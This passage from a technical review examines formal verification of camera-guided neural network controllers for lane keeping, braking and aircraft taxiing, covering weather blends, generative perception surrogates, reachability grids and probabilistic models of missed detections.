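A truck 100 metres away nearly vanishes in the thinner fog but remains clearly visible in the blend. No other value of s fixes this. Setting s = 0.62 gives the right contrast at 20 metres but leaves 38% of the contrast at 100 metres. The family therefore leaves out ordinary thin fog and includes a fog that doesn't exist. The difference may be small for steering, which relies mostly on the nearby road, but it would seriously affect a proof about braking for that truck.

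Blending has the same problem with low sun. On the arterial road, the terrain shades the whole road when the sun is low. A half-strength blend shows a fainter shadow over the whole road. With the sun at an intermediate height, the real shadow would probably have a sharp edge across the lane, which a network might mistake for a lane line.

### Sixteen cases on two roads

The study covers a highway loop, driven in both directions, and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one steering network on clear images and another on a mixture of clear, foggy, night and low-sun images. Because larger networks are harder to verify, they first trained a large network and then taught small ones to imitate it. Keeping the lane took larger networks on the arterial than on the highway.

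Each network drove three laps with each condition at full strength. Separately, Ghalan and colleagues split the range of s into 16 pieces and used the CROWN algorithm to bound how far each condition can shift the steering from its clear-weather value at each camera position. They then averaged the shifts along the road, keeping their signs, and certified a network if the average could not exceed the steering tolerance of 0.0120. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance.

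The table shows the largest distance from the lane's centre during the laps (the limit is 0.67 metres) and whether the network received a certificate.

| Road and training | ReLU units | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 5,152 | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 15,456 | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
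| Arterial, clear-trained | 50,944 | 0.42 m | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 101,888 | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

Certificates in the clear column are uninformative because the deviation from clear weather is zero there by definition. In ten of the other twelve cases, the certification result agrees with how the network drove its laps, and no certified network left its lane. The most useful result is that the highway network trained in clear weather, and never on fog, was certified for fog and drove through it without trouble.

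The six highway matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the value of T in the tolerance formula comes from highway laps. The arterial is the independent test, and four of its six results matched. The arterial's mixed-trained network may also have done well by chance. When Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more of its kind and applied a stricter driving test, none passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

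To cover every combination of strengths, the verifier can treat the arterial's 133 camera positions separately, because the average of the shifts is largest when each position has its own worst strength. It therefore does not have to check the 10¹³³ combinations that a tester would face with ten strengths at each position. With 16 pieces per position, the proof takes 2,128 small calculations and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

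### Failures at intermediate strength

A network can behave well in clear air and in dense fog but badly in between, as the toy network in the first section did at half strength. On the arterial, the clear-trained network appears to do the same. At full strength, its average steering shift is 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check of the rendered images alone would have passed the network in both conditions. The shift is largest at s = 0.41 for fog, where it reaches 1.01 times the tolerance, and at s = 0.60 for low sun, where it reaches 1.87 times. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed between the test cases, and point out that it left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

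The laps don't support that explanation. The network drove them at full strength, not at 0.41 or 0.60, and left the lane even though the computed shift at full strength was within the tolerance. Refusing the certificates was still right, but the method found a different failure from the one in the laps. Something else must have made the car leave the lane, perhaps a large error in one bend that the average hides, or images from off-centre positions that the calculation doesn't include.

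The highway network trained in clear conditions seems to be a third such case when tested in low sun. The car left its lane in uniform low sun, even though no single strength of sun took the network's average outside the tolerance. Only a pattern of strengths that varied along the road did that.

The fog result at s = 0.41 also exceeds the tolerance only slightly. The tolerance depends on T, and reducing T from 1.85 seconds by about a hundredth of a second would bring the shift back within it. The low-sun result exceeds the tolerance by much more. To test either result, one could render both images at every step of a lap and feed the network their blend. Ghalan and colleagues plan to drive at intermediate strengths. Until they do, these failures are predictions about images that real weather may never produce.

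The mixed-trained arterial network drove cleanly in fog and at night but received no certificate for either. The average stays within the tolerance when the fog or darkness has the same strength at every camera position. But when the strength may vary between positions, Ghalan and colleagues found patterns that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. They got these figures by running the network on the patterns, so loose bounds did not cause the failure to certify, and no sound method could have issued the certificates.

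How much a failed proof of this kind matters depends on the weather. Fog drifts across roads in patches, but it is unlikely to form the exact pattern that always pushes the steering the same way. Darkness that comes and goes every few metres is much less likely than patchy fog, except along a row of street lamps. One could limit how quickly s changes along the road, but the values of s at different positions would then depend on one another, and the verifier could no longer treat the positions separately.

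### From average steering to the car's position

A certificate proves that, for every blend at a fixed list of camera positions, the average steering shift stays below the tolerance, but this doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

The largest gap comes from averaging the steering error over a whole lap. Suppose fog shifts the steering by 0.05, or 3.5 degrees, at ten consecutive positions on the arterial and nowhere else. The positions are eight control steps apart, about 14 metres, so the error lasts for some 140 metres. By the bicycle formula, this error would take the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds if uncorrected. Yet the average over 133 positions is only 0.0038, less than a third of the tolerance. An equal error in the opposite direction elsewhere on the lap would reduce the average to zero, and a longer lap with more easy road would also lower it. Averaging over a few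 seconds of driving would fit the physics better than using either a whole lap or the worst single frame, since that is how long an error has to act on the car.

A second problem is that the calculation measures the shift from the network's own clear-weather command, whether or not that command is correct. A network that always steers straight ahead would therefore pass, and only the clear laps rule it out. The tolerance also allows the full 0.67 metres for errors caused by weather, although the mixed-trained arterial network already strays 0.40 metres from the centre on a clear day. Allowing only the remaining 0.27 metres would reduce the tolerance from 0.012 to about 0.005.

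This mattered in the low-sun laps. The mixed-trained arterial network has a certificate for low sun, and on those laps it came as close to the limit as the rounded figures can show. It stayed further from the limit in fog and at night, where it has no certificate.

The calculation is also open-loop, because the verifier only has images from the fixed positions. Ghalan and colleagues present their result as one part of a larger safety argument. The evidence supports using the certificate this way, as a screening test that takes little compute and has agreed with most of the laps so far.

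Even this use of an average doesn't carry over to obstacles. Steering errors in opposite directions can cancel, but a collision depends on the smallest gap at any moment of the drive. At 10 m/s, a car that overlooks a pedestrian for half a second gets 5 metres closer, and braking unnecessarily a minute later doesn't undo that. A small average error can also include one very large error. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian at just one of 133 positions on a lap, its average braking error is still below 1% of full braking.

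### Rain, glare and fog at night

Ghalan and colleagues dropped rain from their study because the simulator draws it at random. Two images from the same position in the same shower show drops in different places, so a blend with one of them covers only that image's arrangement of drops. A complete description would need the position of every streak, which for a hundred streaks means 200 unknown coordinates. Cutting each coordinate's range into 16 pieces would produce far too many combinations to check. Storing the darkest and brightest value of every pixel over many rainy images would avoid the coordinates, but the resulting set would include images with erased or misplaced lane lines, as the pixel-change set does.

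Glare is difficult because a camera records anything brighter than white as white. Suppose white has a brightness of 1, the line 0.6 and the asphalt 0.4, and full glare adds 2 to both. Both pixels become white and the line disappears. Glare half as strong adds 1, which still hides the line. The half-strength blend, however, averages the clear image with the full-glare image, which gives 0.8 for the line and 0.7 for the asphalt, so the line remains visible. The blends therefore leave out the dangerous images, in which partial glare hides the line. Glare also depends on the angle between the camera and the sun, so it can appear or vanish as the car turns, and a verifier would have to recompute it for each heading.

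Covering combined conditions takes more images and many more calculations. Headlights shining into fog at night produce a bright haze that doesn't appear in images of fog alone or night alone, so the combination has to be rendered rather than computed by adding the two separate changes. Two conditions need four images per camera position, and five need 32. With 16 pieces per condition, the number of calculations per position rises from 16 for one condition to 256 for two and more than a million for five. Ghalan and colleagues leave rain, snow, glare, dust and all combinations to future work.

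*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) studies a network that guides taxiing aircraft and performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. The paper treats each condition as a separate scenario that lasts for a fixed time, rather than blending the two, and combines the scenarios into a probabilistic analysis of the whole run. This method handles a drive into a tunnel better than a drive through dusk, when the light matches neither scenario for half an hour.

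Rain changes the car's images and also makes the road slippery, which changes how the car moves. A proof for rain therefore has to link the two effects, for example by pairing images of heavy rain with the longer braking distances of a wet road. A proof that combines those images with dry-road friction covers conditions that don't occur together.

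## Proving that a camera-guided car brakes in time

The next image a braking car records depends on how hard it has braked so far. A closed-loop proof must therefore cover the possible images from every state the car might reach, not just those from a fixed list of camera positions. If the controller receives distance and speed as numbers, a verifier can feed a range of states into the network directly. If the controller receives camera images, the verifier must first turn a range such as "20 to 21 metres from a parked car" into a set of pixel arrays.

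No formula does this for a real street, so a perception surrogate, g, takes the camera's place. This second neural network takes the state s and a few extra numbers z, called latents, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. The loop becomes

s′ = f(s, u(g(s, z)), w), with z ∈ Z

The output of g is the input of u, so the two networks can be joined into one that maps a handful of numbers to a command. Every part of the loop is now a formula, so tools built for controllers without cameras can analyze it. But the proof covers only the images that g can produce.

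### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the taxiing aircraft from the first section. Its surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Here the real images are 10,000 views from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways offset, its heading error and two latent variables, which cover variations such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The joined network therefore has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

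Katz and colleagues divided the space of offsets and headings into a 128 × 128 grid of cells. For each cell, they used a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering commands over all states in the cell and all permitted latents. They then used the equations of motion to compute the range of next states, and counted every cell overlapping that range as reachable. This produced a finite map of which cells can lead to which others.

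They used the map to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, if it starts on the runway with a small heading error. They also followed all starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of heading error. The set of reachable cells shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The set is invariant from then on, so the guarantee has no time limit.

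Julian and colleagues steered this same controller off the taxiway by altering its images. The results don't conflict, because the generator doesn't produce those altered images. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of pixel noise and natural variation to later work.

### Creeping from cell to cell

The cell method overestimates in two ways at each step. It bounds the commands first and the motion afterwards, which made the bounds so loose in Everett's comparison. It then enlarges the resulting set to fill whole cells. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce both errors with two techniques. The first, composition, adds the equations of motion to the network as another layer, so the tool bounds the next state directly. The second, unrolling, joins several copies of the loop into one deep network and rounds to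 whole cells only at the end. On the taxiing problem, the final set shrank from 661 cells to 240.

They also introduced the braking benchmark described in the first section. The start states form a 100 × 100 grid, with each cell covering 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. The GAN generates a greyscale image from the distance and four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01.

Without unrolling, the method proved nothing, even for a car that is 60 metres away and barely moving. At 0.3 m/s, the car covers 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. The computed set extends that far into the next cell, so the method counts the whole cell as reachable, and the next step starts from the edge closest to the obstacle. In the calculation, the car can therefore advance a full cell of 60 centimetres per step, or 12 m/s, until it hits the obstacle. The taxiing aircraft largely avoids this problem because it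 gets a new command only once a second, and in that time a heading error of 10 degrees moves it sideways by about five cells.

Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations from 5,000 random starts per cell found crashes in 3,463 cells. The remaining 3,868 cells, or 38.7% of the grid, were undecided. Chains of more than three steps took too long to analyse.

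Slower control made the proof easier. Only 7.4% of cells stayed undecided when the controller acted 10 times a second instead of 20, and only 3.5% at 5 times a second, although simulations found slightly more unsafe cells at the slower rates.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same effect for the aircraft. They could verify 90% of cells with one command per second, 76% with ten and none with a hundred. Their alternative method treats control as continuous and replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error band. This raised the share to 84%. But for about 80% of cells, verification tools could neither confirm nor refute that the network stays inside its band, so most of the 84% depends on an unproved estimate.

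### A world model with a sun in it

A GAN's latents have no direct physical meaning. A proof for all latents between −0.01 and 0.01 covers some range of images, but nobody can say whether that range includes images with a low sun. Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a different surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model. In the colour version of the braking problem, its only latent is the height of the sun. The first layers draw the scene from the state. The latent then rescales the brightness of whole channels, which changes the scene's appearance but not its geometry.

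The network has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Its training images came from simulated drives in one CARLA town, each with the sun in a fixed position. On frames from other drives, its typical pixel error was 12% of the brightness range, compared with 19% for the GAN that Cai and colleagues used for colour images. The GAN's training images are unpublished and may show a somewhat different scene, so the comparison could overstate the world model's advantage.

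The verification procedure applies increasingly expensive analyses to each cell:

1. Falsification simulates thousands of starts and latents. If one of them leads to a crash, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. Forward analysis bounds distance and speed step by step. The cell is safe if the speed has certainly reached zero before the distance could have. If the bounds are too loose, the software tunes them or splits the cell into as many as 36 pieces, and in three cases 144.
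3. Symbolic analysis bounds several steps at once, as unrolling does.
4. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which states could lead to it in the time that remains. If the forward set at some intermediate step contains none of them, the cell is safe.

The table compares the results with those of the three-step unrolling method. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, which was an Nvidia H100 for the combined procedure. The hardware used for the 374 hours is unknown.

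| Surrogate | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Unrolling | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The combined procedure decided every cell in the grey benchmark. It took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them for the cells that unrolling had left undecided. In the colour version, 1,822 cells are undecided only because they have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, if computing time follows the same pattern as in the grey version.

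The complete result is therefore for the surrogate whose latents have no clear meaning, and the result about sunlight is unfinished. Symbolic analysis decided only three cells in the grey version and none in the colour version, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet found out why.

### Which cells depend on the network

The 3,464 cells with crashes look like a poor record for the controller, but in most of them the car starts too close and too fast. The car's deceleration in the benchmark is

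2.53 + 5.40 × (brake command) m/s²

with a command between 0 and 1, so full braking gives 7.93 m/s². With a deceleration of a and steps of 0.05 seconds, a car at speed v needs approximately

v²/(2a) + 0.025v

to stop. The second term arises because the model updates the distance with the speed at the start of each step. From 10 m/s, full braking takes 6.6 metres. If the car starts closer than that, no controller can save it, since the model has no steering.

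By this formula, about 3,310 cells in the grid contain at least one start from which even full braking can't prevent a crash. In about 3,100 of these, that is true of every start. A sound verifier can't declare any of the 3,310 safe, however good the network is. Among the other cells, only about 150 in the grey version and about 185 in the colour version contain a start from which the controller crashed but full braking would have prevented it.

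The same formula also means that the proof shows less about the network, because the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the brake command is zero. From 10 m/s, it stops in 20 metres without a brake command. In about 3,775 cells, the car stops in time even if the network never brakes, so the proof for these cells would hold for any controller. Any controller would also meet the requirement that the car must eventually stop, since the analysis covers 11.9 seconds and a car at 30 m/s stops within that time without a brake command.

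The network affects the outcome only in the remaining 2,900 or so cells. In the grey version, the combined procedure proved about 95% of these safe. This is a real result about a camera-guided controller, but it is smaller than the figure of 6,536 cells suggests.

Unrolling had proved only 2,669 cells, so it left undecided at least 1,100 cells in which the car needs no braking. The method's rounding caused those failures, so a better network would not have helped. In the grey version, backward analysis produced 3,774 of the proofs, almost exactly the number of cells that need no braking. If these are the same cells, as seems likely, most of the computing time went on the other 2,760, which took up to 22 minutes each.

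Akinwande and colleagues decided over 80% of the grid in the colour result. But if all the cells that need no braking are among those proved safe, the 1,825 undecided cells make up more than 60% of the cells that do need braking.

### The cost of attention layers

The colour result also concerns a modified controller. The released benchmark estimates distance with attention layers, which let every part of an image influence every other part. Verification tools compute poor bounds for these layers. Akinwande and colleagues instead used a simpler convolutional network, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image.

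To measure the difference, they spent about 10 GPU-hours verifying each of three versions, starting with the same block of 100 cells. By the calculation above, the car has to brake in all of these cells, and full braking would always be enough. They proved 120 cells for the convolutional version, finishing the block and moving on to others, and 55 for an attention version of similar size. The attention version at its released size was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the other two, but it was also the hardest to verify. They proved only 10 cells for it, at almost an hour per cell.

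The original GAN for colour images is even harder to verify, because joining it to the controller produced a problem too large for the memory of an H100. Cai and colleagues obtained results for a colour version with attention layers, but left 7.8% of cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues describe that version as simpler because the controller acts only 10 times a second.

### One image per state

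Another way to reduce the computation needed for proofs is to remove the latents. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a surrogate that generates exactly one image for each state. They argue that latents harm verification because the bounds on them have no physical basis. The verifier then has to allow for many images that the camera would never record, and the excess grows with every step.

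On the researchers' own CARLA braking problem, which used grey images of 96 by 96 pixels, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 3.8 times as wide with a GAN as with the deterministic model, which has no latents. On average, 78% of the remaining looseness came from bounding the surrogate and the controller, and the rest came from the car's motion.

However, the set C in the safety claim now contains only one condition, so the proof no longer applies if the sun moves. Geng and colleagues also expect the model to struggle with large changes in lighting. Verification with the sun-latent world model is somewhat slower, but the proof accounts for lighting, which is worth the extra computation for a controller that has to work outdoors.

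The two surrogates also differ in what they learn. Akinwande and colleagues train theirs only to reproduce images. Geng and colleagues also train theirs to draw the same command from the controller as the real image would, and they weight each pixel by how much the command depends on it. This makes sense because the car's motion depends on the image only through the command. Without that part of the training, a surrogate with accurate images still produced drives that differed from the originals about as much as the GAN's did. But a surrogate trained this way is fitted to one controller. When Geng and colleagues gave agreement on the command a very high weight, the images got much worse while the commands stayed accurate. A developer who updates the controller would have to check the surrogate again and probably retrain it.

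### From the surrogate to the camera

The main objection to all these proofs is that they are about the surrogate, and no theorem connects any of these surrogates to a camera. If the camera records an image that the surrogate can't produce, and the controller misreads it, the car may crash even though the theorem is true. Cai and colleagues say explicitly that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

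Such a theorem would need a bound ε such that, in every state, the command for the camera's image differs by at most ε from the command for some image the surrogate can generate. A verifier could then add an error of ±ε to the command, as one more disturbance in W, and a proof that still succeeded would hold for the camera too. But showing that ε covers every image would require a description of every image, and researchers use surrogates because they lack one. They can measure the difference on samples instead.

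Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator can reproduce each of its training images. For each image, they used a verification tool to search the permitted latents for the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from black to white. The worst mismatch for their chosen generator was a slightly shifted edge line. They also narrowed the range of each latent from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced artefacts near the ends of the original range.

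However, images with similar pixels can still lead to different steering. Julian and colleagues made the aircraft leave the taxiway by changing each of 128 pixels by at most 3.5%, a distance of at most 0.4 per image on this scale. The measurement also used the generator's training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers new ones.

Comparing commands is more relevant. In the braking problem of Geng and colleagues, the commands differed by an average of 2.5% of full braking, and the simulated drives deviated from the originals by an average of 4.5% of the state range. These averages don't rule out a crash caused by one bad image sequence. Geng and colleagues propose bounding the deviation statistically, which would make the guarantee probabilistic.

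Physical latents make the claim easier to test. An engineer can record images at a known sun height and compare them with the surrogate's, but cannot set up a street to match a GAN latent of 0.007. However, all the frames that Akinwande and colleagues used come from a simulator, so there is also a gap between the simulator and real streets.

Crashes found in a surrogate are easier to use than proofs. A developer can replay the start state and sun heights in the simulator and see whether the car crashes there too. Akinwande and colleagues cite robotics research in which failures found in a world model carried over to the real system. This is a good reason to search surrogates for failures, but it doesn't justify trusting a cell where the search found none. A surrogate proof rules out crashes that arise as the controller's ordinary errors on familiar images accumulate over a drive, but not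 crashes caused by an unfamiliar image, such as a truck painted the colour of the sky.

### Adding a second road user

The obstacle in the benchmark never moves, and nothing else is on the road. Adding a second vehicle in the same lane would add at least two variables, its distance and speed. With 100 values for each, the grid would grow from 10,000 cells to 100 million. At the grey benchmark's average of about six minutes per cell, verifying the grid would take 10 million GPU-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 GPUs.

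A pedestrian who can walk in any direction adds four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The grid then has a trillion cells and would take about 100 billion GPU-hours. Using only ten values for each of the pedestrian's numbers reduces this to 10 million GPU-hours, but each cell would cover 6 metres of a 60-metre road, which is too coarse to distinguish a pedestrian in front of the car from one beside it.

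Even these estimates are probably too low, because they assume that the computation per cell stays the same. The other road user's choices belong in W, so the reachable sets spread faster. The surrogate also has to draw the second road user from every angle, including when partly hidden behind the first, which requires finer images. With a 90-degree field of view and an image 32 pixels wide, a pedestrian half a metre wide at a distance of 20 metres fills less than half the width of a pixel.

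A verifier can use a non-uniform grid. The tool in *Closing the Loop*, on which the combined procedure builds, proved a six-variable cruise control problem with no camera and a very small start set in half a second, but could not decide a 12-variable quadrotor problem. With a camera, even four variables are difficult. Geng and colleagues let the car's brake strength and base deceleration vary along with distance and speed, and split cells along whichever variable most changed the controller's actions. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 56% of the start set was still undecided, though it spanned only 2 metres of distance and 0.4 m/s of speed and the proof covered only two seconds of driving. The two added variables also stayed constant during each drive, whereas a pedestrian's position would change.

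## Missed detections and guarantees stated as probabilities

A lane keeper can correct a small perception error on the next image, but an obstacle detector's basic error is to miss an obstacle entirely. If it misses a parked car ahead, the controller computes a command suited to an empty road, and the car keeps its speed until the detector finds the parked car in a later frame.

A detector typically computes a score for each possible object and reports the objects whose scores exceed a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more braking for things that aren't there. Truck drivers have complained to US regulators about emergency brakes triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line. In some of the 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, the truck stopped completely in its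 lane. Designers therefore can't eliminate misses by making the detector report everything, so a proof of collision avoidance has to allow for a detector that sometimes misses objects.

### Five frames in a row

Suppose a detector misses a stationary car in 10% of frames, and a crash requires five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Now suppose all the misses have one cause, such as darkness, that affects 10% of approaches and makes the detector miss the car in every frame. The probability is then 10%, ten thousand times as high. Both detectors miss 10% of frames, so a test that only counts missed frames would give the same result for both.

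Most real detectors probably fall between these extremes. If a detector misses 3% of frames by day and 73% at night, and one approach in ten happens at night, the average miss rate is again 10%. The chance of five misses in a row is 2.1%, and almost all of it comes from night approaches.

Consecutive frames are similar, so a detector that misses an object in one frame tends to miss it in the next, and extra frames don't help much. If the chance of a miss in each frame is 10%, using ten frames instead of five makes the chance of missing the object in all of them 100,000 times smaller when the misses are independent, but leaves it at 10% when they share one cause.

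### A detector reduced to probabilities

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the detector works and uses that to compute the probability that the car stops in time, rather than bounding the detector's outputs over a set of images. The car approaches a stationary obstacle, and in each frame the detector reports whether it detects the obstacle. If it does, an automatic emergency braking (AEB) function chooses no, light or full braking based on the car's distance and speed; otherwise, the car doesn't brake. The car must always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

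The method has three steps. The first divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculates the share of images in each bin on which the detector reports the obstacle. The second replaces this share with a confidence interval, because a finite sample gives only an estimate. Cleaveland and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability at least as often as its stated confidence level. With 40 bins, for 95% confidence overall, each bin's interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/40, or 99.875%. The chance that at least one of the 40 intervals is wrong is then at most 5%.

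The third step allows for the detector's performance changing within a bin. In one of their experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a formula that gives the detection probability at a distance of x metres:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

This is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 82% at 20 metres. Across a bin from 30 to 40 metres, the probability ranges from 62% down to 38%. A perfect measurement of the bin's average would give about 50%, which is too optimistic for a car 40 metres away. The method therefore fits a logistic curve, LR, to all the data and widens the interval for each bin s by the amount the curve changes within it:

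[p_low − δ_s, p_high + δ_s], where δ_s = max LR(x) − min LR(x) over x in s

For the bin from 30 to 40 metres, δ_s is 24 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 26% to 74% before any statistical error is included. For a one-metre bin, δ_s is only about 2.5 points, but the bin contains a tenth of the data, so its confidence interval is wider.

These intervals go into an interval Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities and some choices remain open. Each state is a cell covering a range of distances and speeds, and the open choices account for the car being anywhere within its cell. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, calculates the lowest and highest probability of stopping in time over all the open choices and all the probabilities the intervals allow.

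The theorem then says that, with the chosen confidence,

P_min ≤ P(the car stops in time) ≤ P_max

provided that δ_s is at least as large as the true variation in detection probability within each bin. The data can't guarantee this. A logistic curve that depends only on distance can only rise or only fall, so it would smooth over a detector that fails at one particular distance. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory to future work.

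### 330 crashes in 500 runs

For a more realistic test, Cleaveland and colleagues used the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the model from 500 runs in which the car approached the Prius from about 210 metres at a constant 6 m/s. These runs produced 181,000 data points, each pairing a distance with the detector's output. To check the model, they ran another 500 approaches with emergency braking switched on, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them.

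The probability of avoiding a crash was therefore about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 38%. The model's range contained this whole interval for every bin width tested, but the range from an earlier method that treats measured detection rates as exact never did. Without the third step, the method worked only for small bins. When it used the logistic curve's own confidence intervals, it failed for small bins, which suggests that YOLO11's performance doesn't follow such a curve exactly.

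The model passed the test even though the car failed to stop in two out of three approaches. A range that contains 30% to 38% can't guarantee more than a 30% chance of stopping. Cleaveland and colleagues call a model "conservative" if its calculated range contains the true probability. An accurate model of a dangerous car meets that definition, so a safety case needs a lower bound that is high enough as well as valid.

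Some of the crashes may be caused by the braking function rather than by missed detections, because it applies full braking only when both the time to collision and the remaining margin are small. Unlike the detector's accuracy alone, a bound on the whole loop includes such effects.

### Misses that persist

The theorem's proof assumes that the chance of detecting an obstacle depends only on the car's current state. If that chance is 60% at 30 metres, it is 60% whether the detector reported the obstacle in every previous frame or in none. In the experiments, the chance depends only on distance, and the model doesn't include light, weather or the obstacle's colour.

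Whether misses are independent can greatly affect braking. Suppose a car starts 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, must stay more than 5 metres away, receives 20 frames a second and brakes at 8 m/s² in every frame with a detection. With no misses, it needs 25.5 of the available 45 metres to stop. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the car needs about 28 metres on average and gets too close to the obstacle less than once in a million approaches. If the detector instead misses every frame in 10% of approaches and none in the rest, that 10% of approaches end in a crash at full speed.

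The intervals provide some protection against persistent misses. PRISM lets the detection probability take any value within its interval at every step, so the bound holds as long as the chance of detection, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the interval. But the detector that finds the obstacle in 97% of frames by day and 27% at night averages 90%, and with plenty of data its interval might run from 88% to 92%, which excludes both values. The bound may then be far too optimistic.

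One solution is to calculate separate probabilities for day and night, much as the scenario-based analysis of taxiing aircraft does for bright and dark conditions. This works for causes of missed detections that an engineer has thought of and can label in the data. For unknown causes, the model could instead make the probability of a miss depend on whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous frame. If 10% of frames are misses and each miss has an 80% chance of leading to another, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%. This accounts for runs of misses, but not for a kind of vehicle that the detector never recognises, unless the data include that kind of vehicle.

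Persistent misses also make the confidence intervals less reliable, because the Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes independent data. Each constant-speed run produced about 362 images, or eight to nine in every 5-metre bin. If the detection result were always the same for all of a run's images in a bin, the bin would contain 500 independent observations instead of about 4,300, and its interval should be about three times as wide. In all 500 runs the car approached the same red Prius, so the agreement between model and simulation provides little evidence about other vehicles.

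### Counting missed frames instead of assigning probabilities

A worst-case proof would assume that the detector fails whenever that does the most harm. Without a limit on these failures, no car can be proved safe, because the detector could miss the obstacle in every frame until the crash. The verifier therefore has to assume a limit, and in the braking example it is enough to limit the total number of missed frames. At 20 frames a second and no more than 20 m/s, each missed frame uses up at most one metre of the 19.5 metres the car has to spare. The car therefore stops in time if the detector misses at most 19 frames during the approach, in any order.

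This statement contains no probabilities and doesn't require the misses to be independent. An engineer must still show that the detector misses no more than 19 frames per approach, about one second in total. The engineer can test this by counting approaches instead of frames, even if the misses within an approach depend on each other. If 500 independent approaches produce no violation, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of approaches would produce one. But showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million approaches without a violation. The approaches must also represent the real mix of vehicles, light and weather.

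### Confusion matrices on a taxiway

Before this work on braking, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues had used a similar approach for a taxiing aircraft in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). The aircraft's perception network, TaxiNet, estimates offset and heading from camera images. They sorted the offsets into five classes and the headings into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one class with another. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 4,748 (67.5%) correctly and 2,139 as pointing left.

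They then replaced the camera and the network with these error rates and used PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. With confidence intervals added, the analysis was much slower and could cover only four steps within a two-hour limit.

The confidence intervals leave out any error that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook an aircraft pointing left for one pointing right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. If an obstacle detector missed nothing in its test images, the same method would make a missed detection impossible in the model.

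Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime monitor, which rejects an image if values inside the network match a pattern that usually accompanies large errors. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images, and the modelled aircraft was safer when it used only those. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and after a set number of rejections in a row it hands control to the pilot or another fallback. The calculated probability of a handover is very small, but the model gives every new image the same 17.9% chance of rejection, even if the previous image was rejected. Three rejections in a row then have a probability of only 0.6%. If sun glare caused the first rejection, the next image would probably be rejected too, and the probability of three in a row could approach 17.9%.

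The paper describes its analysis as "average-case" rather than "worst-case", and assumes that the distribution of images doesn't change and that the test data are drawn independently. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and used the confusion matrices to decide how to retrain the network. The method suits that purpose well because it shows which perception errors most affect the aircraft's path.

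### A pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds before impact

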